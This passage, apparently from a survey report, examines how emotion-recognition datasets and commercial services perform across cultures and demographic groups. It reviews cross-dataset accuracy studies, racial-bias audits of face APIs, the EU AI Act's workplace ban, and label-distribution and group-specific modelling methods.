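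Accuracy falls further when classifiers trained on photographs are tested on art. In *Dimensional Distribution Emotion State* (Bergeron, Dhossou and colleagues, 2026), a network trained on EmoSet scored 71.1% on EmoSet but 15.6% on the artworks in ArtEmis, where random guessing among eight emotions would score 12.5%. A network trained on ArtEmis scored 39.7% on ArtEmis and 22.6% on EmoSet. The two datasets' labels also differed in kind, because Bergeron and colleagues recalculated the ArtEmis labels partly from what annotators had written about each work.

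A network trained on both collections and a small set of abstract paintings scored 38.9% on ArtEmis and 60.2% on EmoSet. A single network can do fairly well on both because it can distinguish paintings from photographs and label each by its own collection's convention. This doesn't work when two groups of people label the same picture differently, because nothing in the picture indicates which group's label to predict.

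### Training on stock photographs

Panda, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Contemplating Visual Emotions*, started from a photograph of a New Orleans amusement park that had been closed since Hurricane Katrina. Nine of ten students in their laboratory recognised its emotion as negative. A network trained on FI classified it as "amusement" with 99.9% confidence. FI's amusement category is full of photographs of amusement parks, and the collection has no sad photographs of them.

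The team then cross-tested three collections on sentiment alone: a set of 1,269 Twitter pictures, FI, and Emotion-6, a set of 8,350 pictures that the team had gathered and labelled itself (not the older Flickr set called Emotion6). The figures in brackets are the differences, in percentage points, from a network trained on the collection being tested.

| Trained on | Tested on Twitter pictures | Tested on FI | Tested on Emotion-6 |
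|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter pictures | 78.74% | 68.38% (−16.43) | 49.76% (−27.96) |
| FI | 61.41% (−17.33) | 84.81% | 69.22% (−8.50) |
| Emotion-6 | 54.33% (−24.41) | 64.28% (−20.53) | 77.72% |
| Stock photographs | 68.50% (−10.24) | 71.42% (−13.39) | 78.38% (+0.66) |

The network trained on Twitter pictures had the worst result, 49.76% accuracy on Emotion-6. About 61% of the images in Emotion-6 are labeled anger, fear or sadness, so a program that always answered "negative" would have done better.

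The last row shows the team's remedy. They searched a stock-photo website with keywords for 25 emotions and kept about 268,000 pictures, using the search words as labels instead of hiring annotators. Because such labels are unreliable for fine distinctions, they trained the network in three stages, first on positive against negative, then on six emotions and finally on all 25. Staged training scored an average of 72.76% on the three other collections, compared with 68.13% for training on the 25 emotions from the start.

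The stock-photo network lost about 8 points on average, while the networks trained on the other collections lost about 19. On Emotion-6 it slightly outperformed the network trained on that collection. Panda and colleagues credit the variety of the pictures, though the stock set was also more than ten times the size of FI. Variety helps with covariate shift, since a network trained on pictures that include gloomy amusement parks will no longer label a park as fun by default. Variety does not address differences in how viewers feel about the same park. The team discarded pictures with non-English tags, so the labels came from people who described pictures in English.

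Newer networks do better on sentiment. *Robust Image Emotion Classification via Multi-Level Affective Captioning* (2025) reports that a classifier trained only on FI scored between 79% and 81% on three other collections. One of them, Twitter I, is probably the same set of pictures on which Panda and colleagues' FI network had scored 61.41%. Much of the loss in 2018 may therefore have come from weak networks rather than from viewers' disagreements.

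### Two kinds of shift in one number

The cross-tests so far change the pictures and the labellers at the same time. The closed amusement park is a case of covariate shift, since people agreed about it but the network's training data contained nothing similar. The pictures labelled "sadness" in FI that many MultiEmo-Bench annotators found peaceful are a case of differing labels. Both can contribute to a drop from 85% to 61%, and the table does not show how much is due to each.

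*A Deeper Look at Facial Expression Dataset Bias* (Li and Deng, 2019) distinguishes capture bias, a difference in which faces a collection contains and how they were photographed, from category bias, a difference in how annotators apply the emotion words. Li and Deng showed capture bias by training a simple classifier on 500 faces from each of seven collections to identify which collection a new face came from. It was right up to 79% of the time, against 14% for guessing. Panda and colleagues ran the same test on their three collections and got 63.67%, against 33% for guessing.

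The evidence for category bias is weaker, because Li and Deng inferred it from cross-tests in which the faces changed as well as the labels. A network that fails to recognize sad faces from another collection may have learned different criteria for labeling a face sad, or the errors may come from differences in lighting.

The same problem arises when researchers sort the people pictured into cultures. *Beyond Universality* (Singh, Dandapat and colleagues, 2026) uses 23,934 video clips of African, Caucasian, East Asian and South Asian faces. Two annotators and a face-analysis program assigned the groups by appearance. On average across emotions, a network without group information correctly classified 54.2% of clips, while one that adjusted itself to the group correctly classified 61.7%. But the African and South Asian clips came from YouTube, and the team's own annotators labeled them, while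 the other clips and their labels came from an older collection, DFEW. A clip's group therefore also gave the network a lot of information about its source.

The team repeated the comparison within DFEW, where the source is constant. Adjusting for each group separately raised the average from 53.14% to 63.93%. A single adjustment shared by all groups raised it to 58.90%, so about half the gain did not depend on knowing the group. The other five points are better evidence of a difference between groups, though that difference could be in the faces or in how annotators read them.

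### Faces from Sweden and Japan

Inagaki, Ito and colleagues (2022), in *Convolutional neural networks reveal differences in action units of facial expressions*, cross-tested two laboratory collections, one Swedish and one Japanese, of pictures of volunteers posing Ekman's six emotions and a neutral face. They used 60 people from each country. To limit differences in photography, they converted the pictures to grey, gave all the faces the same brightness and contrast, and masked the background. They then took a network that could already recognise objects, retrained its last layers on 40 of the 60 people, and tested it on 12 others. They repeated this 40 times per country.

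| Trained on | Tested on Swedish faces | Tested on Japanese faces |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish faces | 76% | 41% |
| Japanese faces | 50% | 75% |

Random guessing would score 14%. Dailey's earlier network also did best on expressions from the country it was trained on. The Swedish-trained network seldom labelled Japanese faces as happy or angry, and it often labelled neutral and angry Japanese faces as sad. The Japanese-trained network hardly ever labelled Swedish faces as sad.

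Inagaki and colleagues tested what the networks relied on by showing them a computer-generated face and strengthening one of 20 muscle movements at a time. Pulling up the lip corners raised the score for "happy" in both networks. Stretching the mouth open lowered that score slightly in the Swedish-trained network and progressively in the Japanese-trained one as the movement got stronger. The two networks responded quite differently to many other movements.

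Any two laboratories instruct their posers differently, so some of the loss may be unrelated to differences between Sweden and Japan. Li and Deng mention an older program trained on American posed faces. Its performance fell by about 36% on MMI, a European collection, and by about 40% on JAFFE, the Japanese set, so the loss was almost as large on another Western laboratory's images as on Japanese ones. Inagaki and colleagues had only one collection per country and could not make that comparison.

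The labels in both collections record the expression each person was asked to pose, not viewers' judgments of it. The test therefore shows that people in the two collections posed the same emotion differently. It cannot show whether Swedish and Japanese viewers would disagree about a given face.

### Contempt, anger and disgust

*Investigating the Role of Culture on Negative Emotion Expressions in the Wild* (Hughson, Javadi and colleagues, 2021) used 257 YouTube clips showing contempt, anger or disgust in North American, Persian or Filipino videos. Three annotators from each culture labelled that culture's clips, and a clip kept its label if two of them agreed. Software then measured the muscle movements in every frame, and a simple classifier learned to predict the emotion from them.

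| Trained on | Tested on North American clips | Tested on Persian clips | Tested on Filipino clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| North American clips | 66% | 40% | 36% |
| Persian clips | 47% | 37% | 40% |
| Filipino clips | 36% | 30% | 39% |

With three emotions, random guessing would be right 33% of the time. Only the North American column shows an advantage for training on the same culture. In the other two columns, no classifier did much better than chance, including the one trained on the matching culture, so little can be learned from comparing them. Hughson and colleagues suggest that classifiers trained on North American clips did best on the Persian and Filipino clips because people in individualist cultures show emotion more strongly. In their results, North American training did best on the Persian clips, by three points, but not on the Filipino ones. The test clips were a quarter of a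 small set, perhaps 15 per culture, which is too few for a three-point difference to be meaningful.

Other differences between the clips could explain why only the North American ones were predictable. Most of the North American clips came from reality television, talk shows and video diaries, while most of the Persian and Filipino clips came from scripted dramas and films. North American disgust was often a reaction to food. In the other two sets it was more often a reaction to a person's behaviour, which people may not wrinkle their noses at. Annotators also agreed less on the Persian and Filipino clips, with Fleiss' kappa values of 0.59 and 0.40, compared with 0.83 for the North American clips.

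*The Many Faces of Anger* (Javadi and Lim, 2021) used 104 North American and 97 Persian clips. Five annotators from the matching culture labelled each clip without sound, choosing one or more of six negative emotions. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.252 for the North American clips and 0.076 for the Persian ones. If Persian viewers hardly agree about silent clips of Persian actors, a classifier is unlikely to predict their labels accurately, whatever its training set. The number of emotions to choose from may have lowered agreement. Hand gestures may also matter, since the software measured only the head and face.

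### Six cultures on which foreign training did no harm

Mathur, Adolphs and Matarić (2022), in *Towards Intercultural Affect Recognition*, got the opposite result. They used 510 clips from SEWA, a collection of paired conversations between British, Chinese, German, Greek, Hungarian and Serbian volunteers. Five annotators from the speaker's own culture continuously rated valence and arousal, and the team used these ratings on a 0 to 1 scale. The team trained one model per culture on face and voice measurements and tested each model on all six cultures. The table shows the typical error, so lower is better.

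| Speakers tested | Model trained on the same culture | Models trained on the other five |
|---|---|---|
| British | 0.39 | 0.35–0.36 |
| Chinese | 0.25 | 0.21–0.25 |
| German | 0.25 | 0.22–0.24 |
| Greek | 0.31 | 0.27–0.30 |
| Hungarian | 0.51 | 0.37–0.38 |
| Serbian | 0.20 | 0.20–0.21 |

Of the 30 models tested on a culture other than the one they were trained on, 27 matched or beat the model trained on the test culture. Mathur and colleagues conclude that such models could be used for cultures where nobody has collected labels.

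SEWA differs from the other collections in ways that make this believable. All the volunteers watched four advertisements and then discussed the last one with someone from their own culture, so the recordings differ less from one another than a talk show does from a Persian drama. The models predicted ratings on scales rather than emotion words, and Srinivasan and Martinez found that speakers of five languages agreed more on whether a face was positive than on its emotion. The models also followed expressions over time, whereas a photograph shows only one moment.

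A second measure in the same study casts doubt on this conclusion. The concordance correlation, which is 1 when predictions match the ratings perfectly and 0 when they do not follow them at all, was between −0.06 and 0.06 for all 36 combinations, including the six in which training and test culture matched. A program that gave every moment of every clip the same mid-range rating would also have a concordance of 0. Its error would depend on how widely the test ratings were spread and hardly at all on the training data, which is the pattern in the table. The Hungarian model's error on Hungarians, the largest in the study, seems more likely to reflect a failure of training than anything particular to Hungary.

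The comparison is therefore between models that had learned very little, and it does not show whether a model that could track arousal in the British data would also track it in the Serbian data. Mathur and colleagues based their analysis on the error and left the low concordance for future work. *Multimodal Behavior Analysis and Impact of Culture on Affect* (Nourivandi, Aathreya and Canavan, 2024) describes a model for estimating engagement in children with autism that did not transfer between Asian and European children, whose levels of engagement differed greatly.

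Nourivandi and colleagues also found that SEWA's arousal ratings were lowest for the British. British speakers may have been calmer, or British annotators may give lower ratings to the same behaviour. The SEWA ratings cannot be used to distinguish these explanations, because every annotator rated only people from their own culture.

### Identical images with labels from both groups

To separate the two kinds of shift, researchers would need images from both populations, each labeled by both populations. The table gives invented accuracies on new images for a network trained on group A's images with group A's labels.

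| | Scored on A's labels | Scored on B's labels |
|---|---|---|
| A's images | 80% | 66% |
| B's images | 70% | 58% |

An ordinary cross-test gives only the 80% and 58% figures. The 10-point drop down the first column comes from the images, because the raters stay the same, and the 14-point drop along the first row comes from the labels, because the images stay the same.

That 14-point gap does not by itself show concept shift, because B's labels may be noisier, as the Persian ones were. To check, researchers can train a second network on the same images from A with B's labels. If it scores 78% on B's labels, those labels are predictable and the first network misjudged how B labels the images. If it also scores 66%, B's labels are hard to predict, and the test provides no evidence that the groups read the images differently.

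The top row is enough to measure concept shift alone, and it needs no new images. ArtECulture already has such labels for three languages, and Ding and colleagues collected them for age and gender groups within the United States. For faces, Hughson and colleagues proposed in 2021 that members of one culture label clips of people from another. In SEWA, Greek annotators could rate silent video of the British speakers. If they also rated the British as calm, the difference would come from the speakers.

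## Commercial emotion-reading systems and the law

Anyone can examine the labels in a public collection such as FI or AffectNet. Companies that sell emotion recognition seldom publish their labels, so outsiders have to audit the finished product by submitting photographs of people from different groups and comparing the scores.

### Smiling basketball players

Rhue (2018), in *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions*, audited two commercial services, Microsoft's Face API and the Chinese service Face++. The test pictures were official portraits of 400 professional basketball players, similar in age, sex, build and clothing, all looking at the camera. On average, Face++ gave Black players anger scores twice as high as white players', and Microsoft's service gave them contempt scores three times as high.

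White players might simply have smiled more, so Rhue matched the players on their smiles. The technique, coarsened exact matching, sorts cases into bands (here, by how broadly a player smiles) and compares Black and white players only within the same band. The Face++ gap remained at every degree of smiling. Microsoft's gap appeared when a player's expression was ambiguous and disappeared as the smile widened. The Conversation's *Emotion-reading tech fails the racial bias test*, which Rhue wrote, gives the Face++ scores of two players:

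| Player | Smile (out of 100) | Happy | Angry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darren Collison (Black) | 48.7 | 39.2% | 27% |
| Gordon Hayward (white) | 48.1 | 59.7% | 0.13% |

"Happy" is the top emotion for both men. An audit that recorded only the top emotion for each face, as most accuracy tests do, would find no difference between them.

Matching players on smiles does not control for the rest of the face. If more of the Black players happened to lower their eyebrows, for example, that could raise their anger scores. The team portraits also have no known correct emotion labels, because nobody asked the players how they felt. *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* (2025) adds that Rhue's test set was small and had only two race labels.

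### Faces with a known expression

Kyriakou, Kleanthous and colleagues (2020), in *Emotion-based Stereotypes in Image Analysis Services*, dealt with some of these problems by using the Chicago Face Database. Its volunteers wear the same grey T-shirt against a white background and pose requested expressions. The team submitted 990 pictures of Black and white people to services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Google's service showed no significant difference by race or gender. The other two differed in three comparisons, all involving the score for anger (Microsoft's are rescaled here to run from 0 to 100):

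| Service and pictures | Black people | White people |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, men posing anger | 57.7 | 39.1 |
| Microsoft, men posing anger | 41.7 | 17.5 |
| Amazon, women posing happiness | 2.3 | 0.8 |

Kyriakou and colleagues interpret this as the stereotype of the "angry black man", but the men in the first two rows were posing anger, so the higher scores mean that the services recognised anger better in Black men than in white men. This is still unequal treatment, since a security company screening crowds for angry faces would stop Black men more often than equally angry white men. Only the third row shows anger attributed to people who were not posing it, and the gap there is 1.4 points out of 100. None of the services differed significantly by race on neutral or fearful faces, where a stereotype would be most likely to affect the scores.

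The team also asked 321 crowd workers in the United States and 371 in India to name the emotion in the 610 non-neutral pictures. The American workers recognised posed anger in 67% of both the Black and the white men, and the Indian workers recognised it in 44% of the Black men and 50% of the white men. Neither group showed the services' pattern. However, the platform accepted only workers with at least 70% accuracy, and Kyriakou and colleagues acknowledge that this may have hidden some bias.

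### What an audit cannot trace

An audit can show that a service scores groups differently, but not why. Annotators may have labelled the same expression differently depending on the face, as Chen and Joo found for men and women in public collections. The training pictures may have included few smiling Black men, or training may have amplified a small imbalance. All three would produce the same scores, and only someone with the vendor's pictures and labels could tell them apart.

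Researchers can examine public datasets more closely than commercial systems. In *Faces of Fairness*, Hosseini, Fard and Mahoor (2025) found significant demographic bias, most notably by race, in all four datasets they examined (AffectNet, ExpW, Fer2013 and RAF-DB). AffectNet had the most bias and Fer2013 the least. The researchers also tested seven networks and found that high accuracy did not guarantee fairness between groups.

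The little that is known about commercial emotion labels suggests that the annotators deserve as much attention as the faces. Affectiva, a US start-up, collected videos of more than 10 million people's expressions from 87 countries, but the crowd workers who labelled them were mostly in Cairo. Sampling 87 countries makes the images more varied, but it is weak evidence that the product works worldwide, because the labels mostly record how people in one city read those faces.

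A human reviewer may not catch an emotion-reading system's errors. In *The Anchoring Effect, Algorithmic Fairness, and the Limits of Information Transparency*, Rhue had three commercial services and a group of people label the emotions in two sets of faces. The services were highly inconsistent with one another. People who could see a service's scores tended to rely on them, and telling them how fair or unfair the service was did not lead them to discount the scores they should have.

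### General models on faces

General multimodal models can now name the emotion in a face without a dedicated emotion-reading product. *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models in Identifying Human Facial Emotions* tested three models from 2024 on 672 posed expressions by 43 actors. EMHIC Global's *Can AI Read Human Emotions?* reports that GPT-4o matched the intended expression 86% of the time, Gemini 2.0 Experimental 84% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 74%. Accuracy did not differ significantly by the actor's sex or race.

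This is weaker evidence of equal treatment than it sounds. With 43 actors, each racial group is small, so the test could easily miss a moderate gap. Accuracy also counts only the chosen label, so Face++ would have passed such a test on Collison and Hayward.

Tests that use scores instead of labels have found differences between demographic groups. *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025) had models rate the intensity of emotion in videos of people speaking, and reported systematic, though sometimes modest, bias by the speaker's gender. The models did comparatively poorly on recordings of real parliamentary speeches. *Ask Me Again Differently* (2025) measured the probability that a model would answer "yes" to questions such as whether the person in a picture looks affectionate. The differences between demographic groups were statistically significant in every model, though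 such differences can be small.

In *FairLens*, the largest recent audit, Khazaie, Radwan and Raza (2026) gave eight models more than 100,000 pairs of a face and a question about hiring, legal or healthcare decisions. The main failure, more than unequal treatment, was that the models routinely inferred qualifications, threat or illness from a face when they should have declined to answer. The worst model did so on 99% of the questions that a face cannot answer. Lehr, Lothe and Banaji (2026), in *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, likewise found that GPT-4o judged competence and trustworthiness from facial features, even in the faces of other primates. Neither study is about emotion labels, but both matter for interpreting audits, because a model that finds every applicant equally threatening passes a test of equal treatment even though it has no basis for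 its answers.

### Job interviews and railway stations

Scientific American's *Your Boss Wants to Spy on Your Inner Feelings* describes companies and authorities using or testing emotion-reading systems to assess job candidates, detect threats at border checkpoints and monitor classrooms for boredom. Outsiders rarely learn how these systems perform, and the best-documented disputes have been about consent and validity.

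HireVue, a US company, sold employers software that scored recorded job interviews partly on the candidate's facial movements. In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission that the assessments were unproven and could be biased. HireVue announced in early 2021 that it had dropped the facial analysis, saying it added too little to be worth the concern it caused. The company did not concede that the scores had been biased, and no public audit established whether they were.

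In Britain, Network Rail tested cameras at several large stations and sent images of passengers to an Amazon service that estimated their age, sex and emotions. Documents about the trials, obtained by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, became public in 2024. According to the documents, the emotion data could one day be used to measure passenger satisfaction. Critics objected that most passengers did not know about the analysis. The contractor said it had stopped analysing emotions during the trials.

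In an interview with Smith Brain Trust (2022), Rhue pointed to research suggesting that African Americans often have to exaggerate positive emotions to be thought as positive as others. A Black sales assistant whose employer used software like Microsoft's would have had a similar incentive to exaggerate, because the racial gap in Microsoft's scores closed only when the smile was broad.

### Microsoft's withdrawal

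In June 2022 Microsoft announced that its face service would no longer infer emotions, and gave existing customers a year to stop using the feature. It cited the lack of scientific agreement on what emotions are and the difficulty of generalising such inferences across uses, regions and demographic groups. It kept the feature for some accessibility tools, such as an app that describes people's faces to blind users. Amazon, whose service was used in the station trials, did not make the same change.

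Withdrawing an emotion-reading feature has less effect now that a developer can send a photograph to a general-purpose AI model and ask how the person feels. A law that regulates emotion reading in any product can cover both cases.

### What the EU prohibits

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act forbids selling or using AI to infer people's emotions at work or in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025 (Marassi, 2025, *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*). Two days later the European Commission approved non-binding guidelines on how to interpret it.

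Recital 44, part of the Act's introductory reasoning, gives two main grounds for the ban. The scientific ground is that emotional expression varies across cultures and situations, and even within one person over time, so the systems are unreliable and generalise poorly. This is close to Barrett's side of the universality dispute. The other ground is the imbalance of power between employers and workers, or schools and students. The scientific ground would apply equally to a shop or a border checkpoint, so limiting the ban to work and education makes sense only in combination with the argument about power.

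The guidelines' examples show where the boundary lies. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*, Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses* and Human Resources Director's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* report most of the examples in the table.

| Use | Covered by the ban? |
|---|---|
| Inferring a job applicant's emotions from face or voice | yes |
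| Inferring an employee's emotions from keystrokes | yes |
| Detecting that an employee is smiling | no |
| Concluding from the smile that the employee is happy | yes |
| Inferring emotions from written text alone | no |
| Detecting a pilot's fatigue or pain | no |
| Analysing the voices of a call centre's customers | no |

The distinction between a smile and happiness may be hard to apply, since an employer who receives a daily count of each worker's smiles will probably draw the forbidden conclusion about the worker's happiness without any software. The call-centre example is also awkward, because the customer and the employee are on the same recording. Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (2025) predicts that the guidelines' nuances will cause difficulties in practice.

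The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring a person's emotions from their biometric data, such as their face or voice. A program trained on EmoSet to predict how viewers will feel about a landscape uses no biometric data from those viewers, so the definition does not cover it, even if its predictions are wrong for viewers in another country. An employer who used a general model to infer an applicant's emotions from a video would fall under the ban, even if the developer never sold the model for that purpose.

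### Rules for permitted systems

Outside work and education, emotion recognition is legal in the EU but subject to other duties. The EU amended the Act in 2026, changing the dates but keeping the ban on emotion recognition in work and education. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* gives 27 July 2026 as the day the amendments took effect.

| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ban at work and in education | in force since 2 February 2025 |
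| Duty to tell people that a system is reading their emotions | in force since 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk systems, including permitted emotion recognition | postponed from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |

According to the National Law Review, the postponement does not affect the duty to notify people. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date for the high-risk rules.

The postponed duties matter most for biased labels. Article 10 of the Act requires developers of high-risk systems to manage how they collect and label their data, check it for bias, and make it sufficiently representative of the people the system will be used on. Affectiva's dataset, with faces from 87 countries, might well meet the last requirement. The article does not explicitly require the annotators to be representative, so a regulator would have to raise their makeup as a possible source of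 bias. Developers will have to give their technical documentation to the authorities but not to the public, so independent auditors may still not see the labels.

Other governments may also introduce bans. In October 2026, *California moves to bar AI emotion-reading tools at work* (Santiago, 2026) reported that the state was moving to prohibit both mood-predicting technology and the collection of neural data.

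### The case for permitted uses

Developers argue that emotion recognition has uses in which errors do little harm or the benefits are large. Quartz's *Amazon and Microsoft claim AI can read human emotions* mentions robots that understand people better and cars that detect road rage. Companies already sell the technology for market research. Scientific American reports that one of them, Zenus, told Hilton Hotels that guests at an event had found puppies and ice cream more engaging than the open bar.

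The argument is strongest where a company needs only the average reaction of a crowd, since averages of many faces were far more informative than single faces in Cowen and colleagues' video study. But averaging cannot remove a bias that affects the whole crowd. A hotel in Osaka that used an American model without adjusting it for fainter Japanese expressions might conclude that its guests were bored. Averaging also cannot help a car detect road rage, because there is only one driver to assess.

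Medical uses have a clearer potential benefit, since facial expressions may help doctors identify mental health problems and neurocognitive disorders. Researchers who tested GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude give this as a reason to study the models. All three models did worst on fear, which they mistook for surprise in 36% to 52% of cases. The faces in the test belonged to actors following instructions, not to patients.

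## Trials of methods for reducing the mismatch

Several teams have tried to change emotion labels, or the way a model learns from them, so that predictions fit more of the people a system serves. Some aim to remove the influence of culture from the labels, while others aim to predict it.

### Removing cultural influence or predicting it

In 2025, Blanchini, Dimitri and colleagues argued in *Semiotic-Based Construction of a Large Emotional Image Dataset with Neutral Samples* that annotators' tastes, experiences and cultural background must not bias emotion labels, so they built a dataset of 107,117 pictures without using annotators. They paired 20 common English nouns, such as "city", with opposite adjectives, such as "beautiful" and "ugly", and searched Google Images for each combination. The adjective determined whether a picture was labelled positive or negative, and words such as "ordinary"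 supplied the neutral pictures. About half of the positive and negative pictures came instead from searches of two photography sites for words such as "dirtiness".

Every noun appears in all three classes, so a network can't learn that cities are pleasant and has to find what makes one city attractive and another grim. This addresses covariate shift, as Panda and colleagues' varied stock photographs did. The team trained the same type of network on four collections and tested each version on the positive and negative pictures in two psychology sets, the IAPS and the Geneva Affective Picture Database (GAPED):

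| Trained on | Accuracy on IAPS | Accuracy on GAPED |
|---|---|---|
| Blanchini and colleagues' collection | 95.65% | 92.21% |
| EmoSet | 93.76% | 91.19% |
| FI | 90.28% | 86.57% |
| VSO, an older set built from adjective-noun searches | 84.27% | 82.29% |

Searches alone therefore did at least as well as paid annotators. But the IAPS norms come from American students, so the first column measures agreement with Americans. The method also produces labels that reflect the culture of people who describe pictures in English instead of the annotators' culture. Blanchini and colleagues acknowledge that cultural factors remain an issue and suggest searching in other languages to build collections for particular cultures.

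Removing cultural influence makes sense for some purposes. A psychologist comparing fear in ten countries needs pictures that frighten people in all ten. It also makes sense when the correct label doesn't depend on the viewer. Chen and Joo's correction for smiles is an example, because the same muscle movement should not count as happier on a woman's face than on a man's.

*Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (Sirotkina, 2026) argues that for judgements such as sentiment, models should predict the disagreement that follows people's social identities. The paper separates this from disagreement caused by overlapping categories, poor images, restrictive questions or unreliable annotators, which better design can reduce. "Weak perspectivism" accepts that annotators differ but still combines their answers into one label, which for sentiment favours whichever group supplied the most annotators.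 "Strong perspectivism" keeps the full range of answers, but on factual questions it may treat mistakes as points of view.

A company that wants to know how an advertisement will make people in Cairo feel needs to predict the influence of their culture. *When Conservatives See Red but Liberals Feel Blue* (2025) finds that annotators' gender and politics were associated with different labels on American images and Dutch texts. To address this, it considers adjusting labels to account for who gave them, weighting them to match a target population, and modelling the subgroups separately.

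### Predicting a distribution of labels

A model can learn to predict how viewers' votes will split, without any information about the viewers. *AffectDelta* (2026), a project on image editing, trained such a predictor in two stages. A network first learned from EmoSet's single labels. The team then retrained its last layers on Flickr-LDL and Twitter-LDL, two collections that keep the votes for each picture. The penalty during this second stage was the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted shares p are from the annotators' shares q:

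penalty = sum over emotions of q × ln(q ÷ p)

Suppose 60% of viewers feel contentment at a picture and 40% feel sadness. The table compares the penalty for two possible predictions.

| Model's prediction | Trained on the majority label | Trained on the vote shares |
|---|---|---|
| 95% contentment, 5% sadness | 0.05 | 0.56 |
| 60% contentment, 40% sadness | 0.51 | 0 |

Training on the majority label pushes the model towards a confidence that viewers do not share. Training on the shares rewards the accurate answer.

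The available vote collections are a weak basis for reducing the mismatch. Chen and colleagues report in the MultiEmo-Bench paper that contentment is the most common emotion for 59% of the pictures in Flickr-LDL and 75% in Twitter-LDL. Flickr-LDL has 11 votes per picture and Twitter-LDL has eight. If a quarter of viewers feel an emotion, its share measured from eight votes is typically off by about 15 percentage points.

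Current multimodal models also lose some of the minority reactions. In MultiEmo-Bench, they were worse than a panel of ten people at judging how strong each emotion was. The human panel had a Wasserstein distance of 0.097, where lower is better, and the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, had 0.160. GPT-5.1 often gave low scores to every emotion except the one it rated strongest, so its scores could fail to show that a picture saddens a third of viewers.

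A distribution of labels also doesn't show who disagrees. As Sirotkina points out, a picture that divides Democrats from Republicans can produce the same split as one that divides young from old. A developer who wants to serve one of those groups needs a model that distinguishes them.

### A classifier with one answer for each party

Gasparyan and Sirotkina (2024), in *Decoding Visual Sentiment of Political Imagery*, built such a model for photographs of immigration. They collected 816 images, 315 from the social media accounts of American news outlets and 501 from stock-photo agencies. They ran two online surveys in the United States, with 3,000 people in April 2022 and 2,000 in March 2024, and used only the answers of Democrats and Republicans. Each person rated ten random images from 1 to 7 on four questions. Democrats and Republicans answered two of these differently: whether the image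 showed its subjects in a negative or positive light, and whether the people in it looked dangerous or harmless. Because both questions are about the image and its subjects, the labels record judgements of these rather than the emotions viewers felt.

For each image, the team averaged the ratings within each party and labeled the image negative if the average was 3 or less, positive if it was 5 or more, and neutral otherwise. On the first question, Republicans' averages gave 212 images a negative label, and Democrats' averages gave 32. The parties' labels therefore differ on at least 180 images, or 22%. If a model gives one answer per image, its error rates against the two parties' labels must add up to at least 22%.

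The team's solution was a single network that predicts both the Democratic and the Republican label. They started from networks that could already recognise objects (ResNet50V2, DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-169) and added a separate final layer for each label. Both labels use the same earlier layers. Training reduces a weighted sum of the errors on the two labels, so both parties' ratings shape the shared layers.

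Gasparyan and Sirotkina state that the approach improves accuracy, but they report no results for a network trained on a single shared label, so the gain is unknown. Their network can be compared only with a program that always answers "neutral", whose accuracy can be calculated from their label counts. The network's figures are averages over five splits of the data into training and test images.

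| Question | Party | Network | Always "neutral" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative or positive light | Democrats | 85% | 86% |
| Negative or positive light | Republicans | 65% | 67% |
| Dangerous or harmless | Democrats | 64% | 60% |
| Dangerous or harmless | Republicans | 73% | 77% |

The network was more accurate than the constant answer in only one row, but it had learned slightly more than its accuracy indicates. On Republicans' answers to the first question, its weighted F1 score, which gives no credit for classes a program never predicts, was 0.60, compared with 0.54 for the constant answer. On Democrats' answers to the second question, it was 0.62, compared with about 0.46. The network's other two F1 scores were almost equal to those of the constant answer. A version that predicted the average rating as a number was less stable. For Democrats on the first question, its typical error was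 0.48 points in one of the five splits and about 2 points in the other four.

The study therefore shows that the parties' labels differ, but it is weak evidence that a network can predict the difference from the picture, because the network had only 816 images to learn from and most were labelled neutral. Some of those neutral labels result from averaging within a party. If half of the Republicans rate an image 1 and the other half rate it 7, the average is 4 and the image is labelled neutral, although none of them rated it neutral. The team criticises the same effect when researchers average over both parties.

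### More groups and individual viewers

Sirotkina followed this with a larger classifier, trained on about 82,000 ratings of 1,264 political images by 5,575 American adults. The images also covered guns, abortion, LGBT+ rights and the 6 January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. The classifier predicts whether two groups will rate an image similarly or one will rate it substantially higher. Sirotkina trained a separate version for each of 112 pairs of groups and reports accuracy on whichever outcome was harder to predict, where guessing would score about 50%. Accuracy was 68.7% for Democrats against Republicans, 78.9% for liberals against conservatives, and 82.0% for Democratic women against Republican women.

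Accuracy was only 50% to 58% for age, gender, education and other demographic divisions, mainly because the groups were small. Sirotkina randomly split the people in each group into halves, calculated the gap between groups from each half, and correlated the two sets of results. The correlation was 0.74 for party, 0.27 for age, 0.20 for gender and 0.11 for Hispanic ethnicity. An image had about 30 raters from each party but sometimes only seven to ten from an age group, so much of the measured age gap was noise that no classifier could predict.

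A second version learned from individual ratings and the raters' characteristics, so ratings from young viewers of one picture helped it predict how young viewers would rate a similar one. It then compared its predictions for two imaginary viewers who differed in only one characteristic, such as age. This raised accuracy to 68.9% for age, 62.0% for gender and 61.0% for education, but income remained unpredictable. Pooling ratings this way is a practical answer to the objection that small groups give noisy labels, though it works only if the group reacts consistently to similar pictures.

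The gender results also show why one correction per group may not be enough. Women rated 76% of the images about guns higher than men did, but men gave the higher rating to 78% of the images about LGBT+ rights. A model that raised every score for women would therefore move them in the wrong direction for most of the LGBT+ rights images.

Sirotkina expects no such divisions over landscapes or abstract patterns, because they don't engage political identity. That may hold for American parties, but it doesn't hold for other groups. Speakers of English, Chinese and Arabic often chose different emotions for the artworks in ArtECulture, few of which are about current politics.

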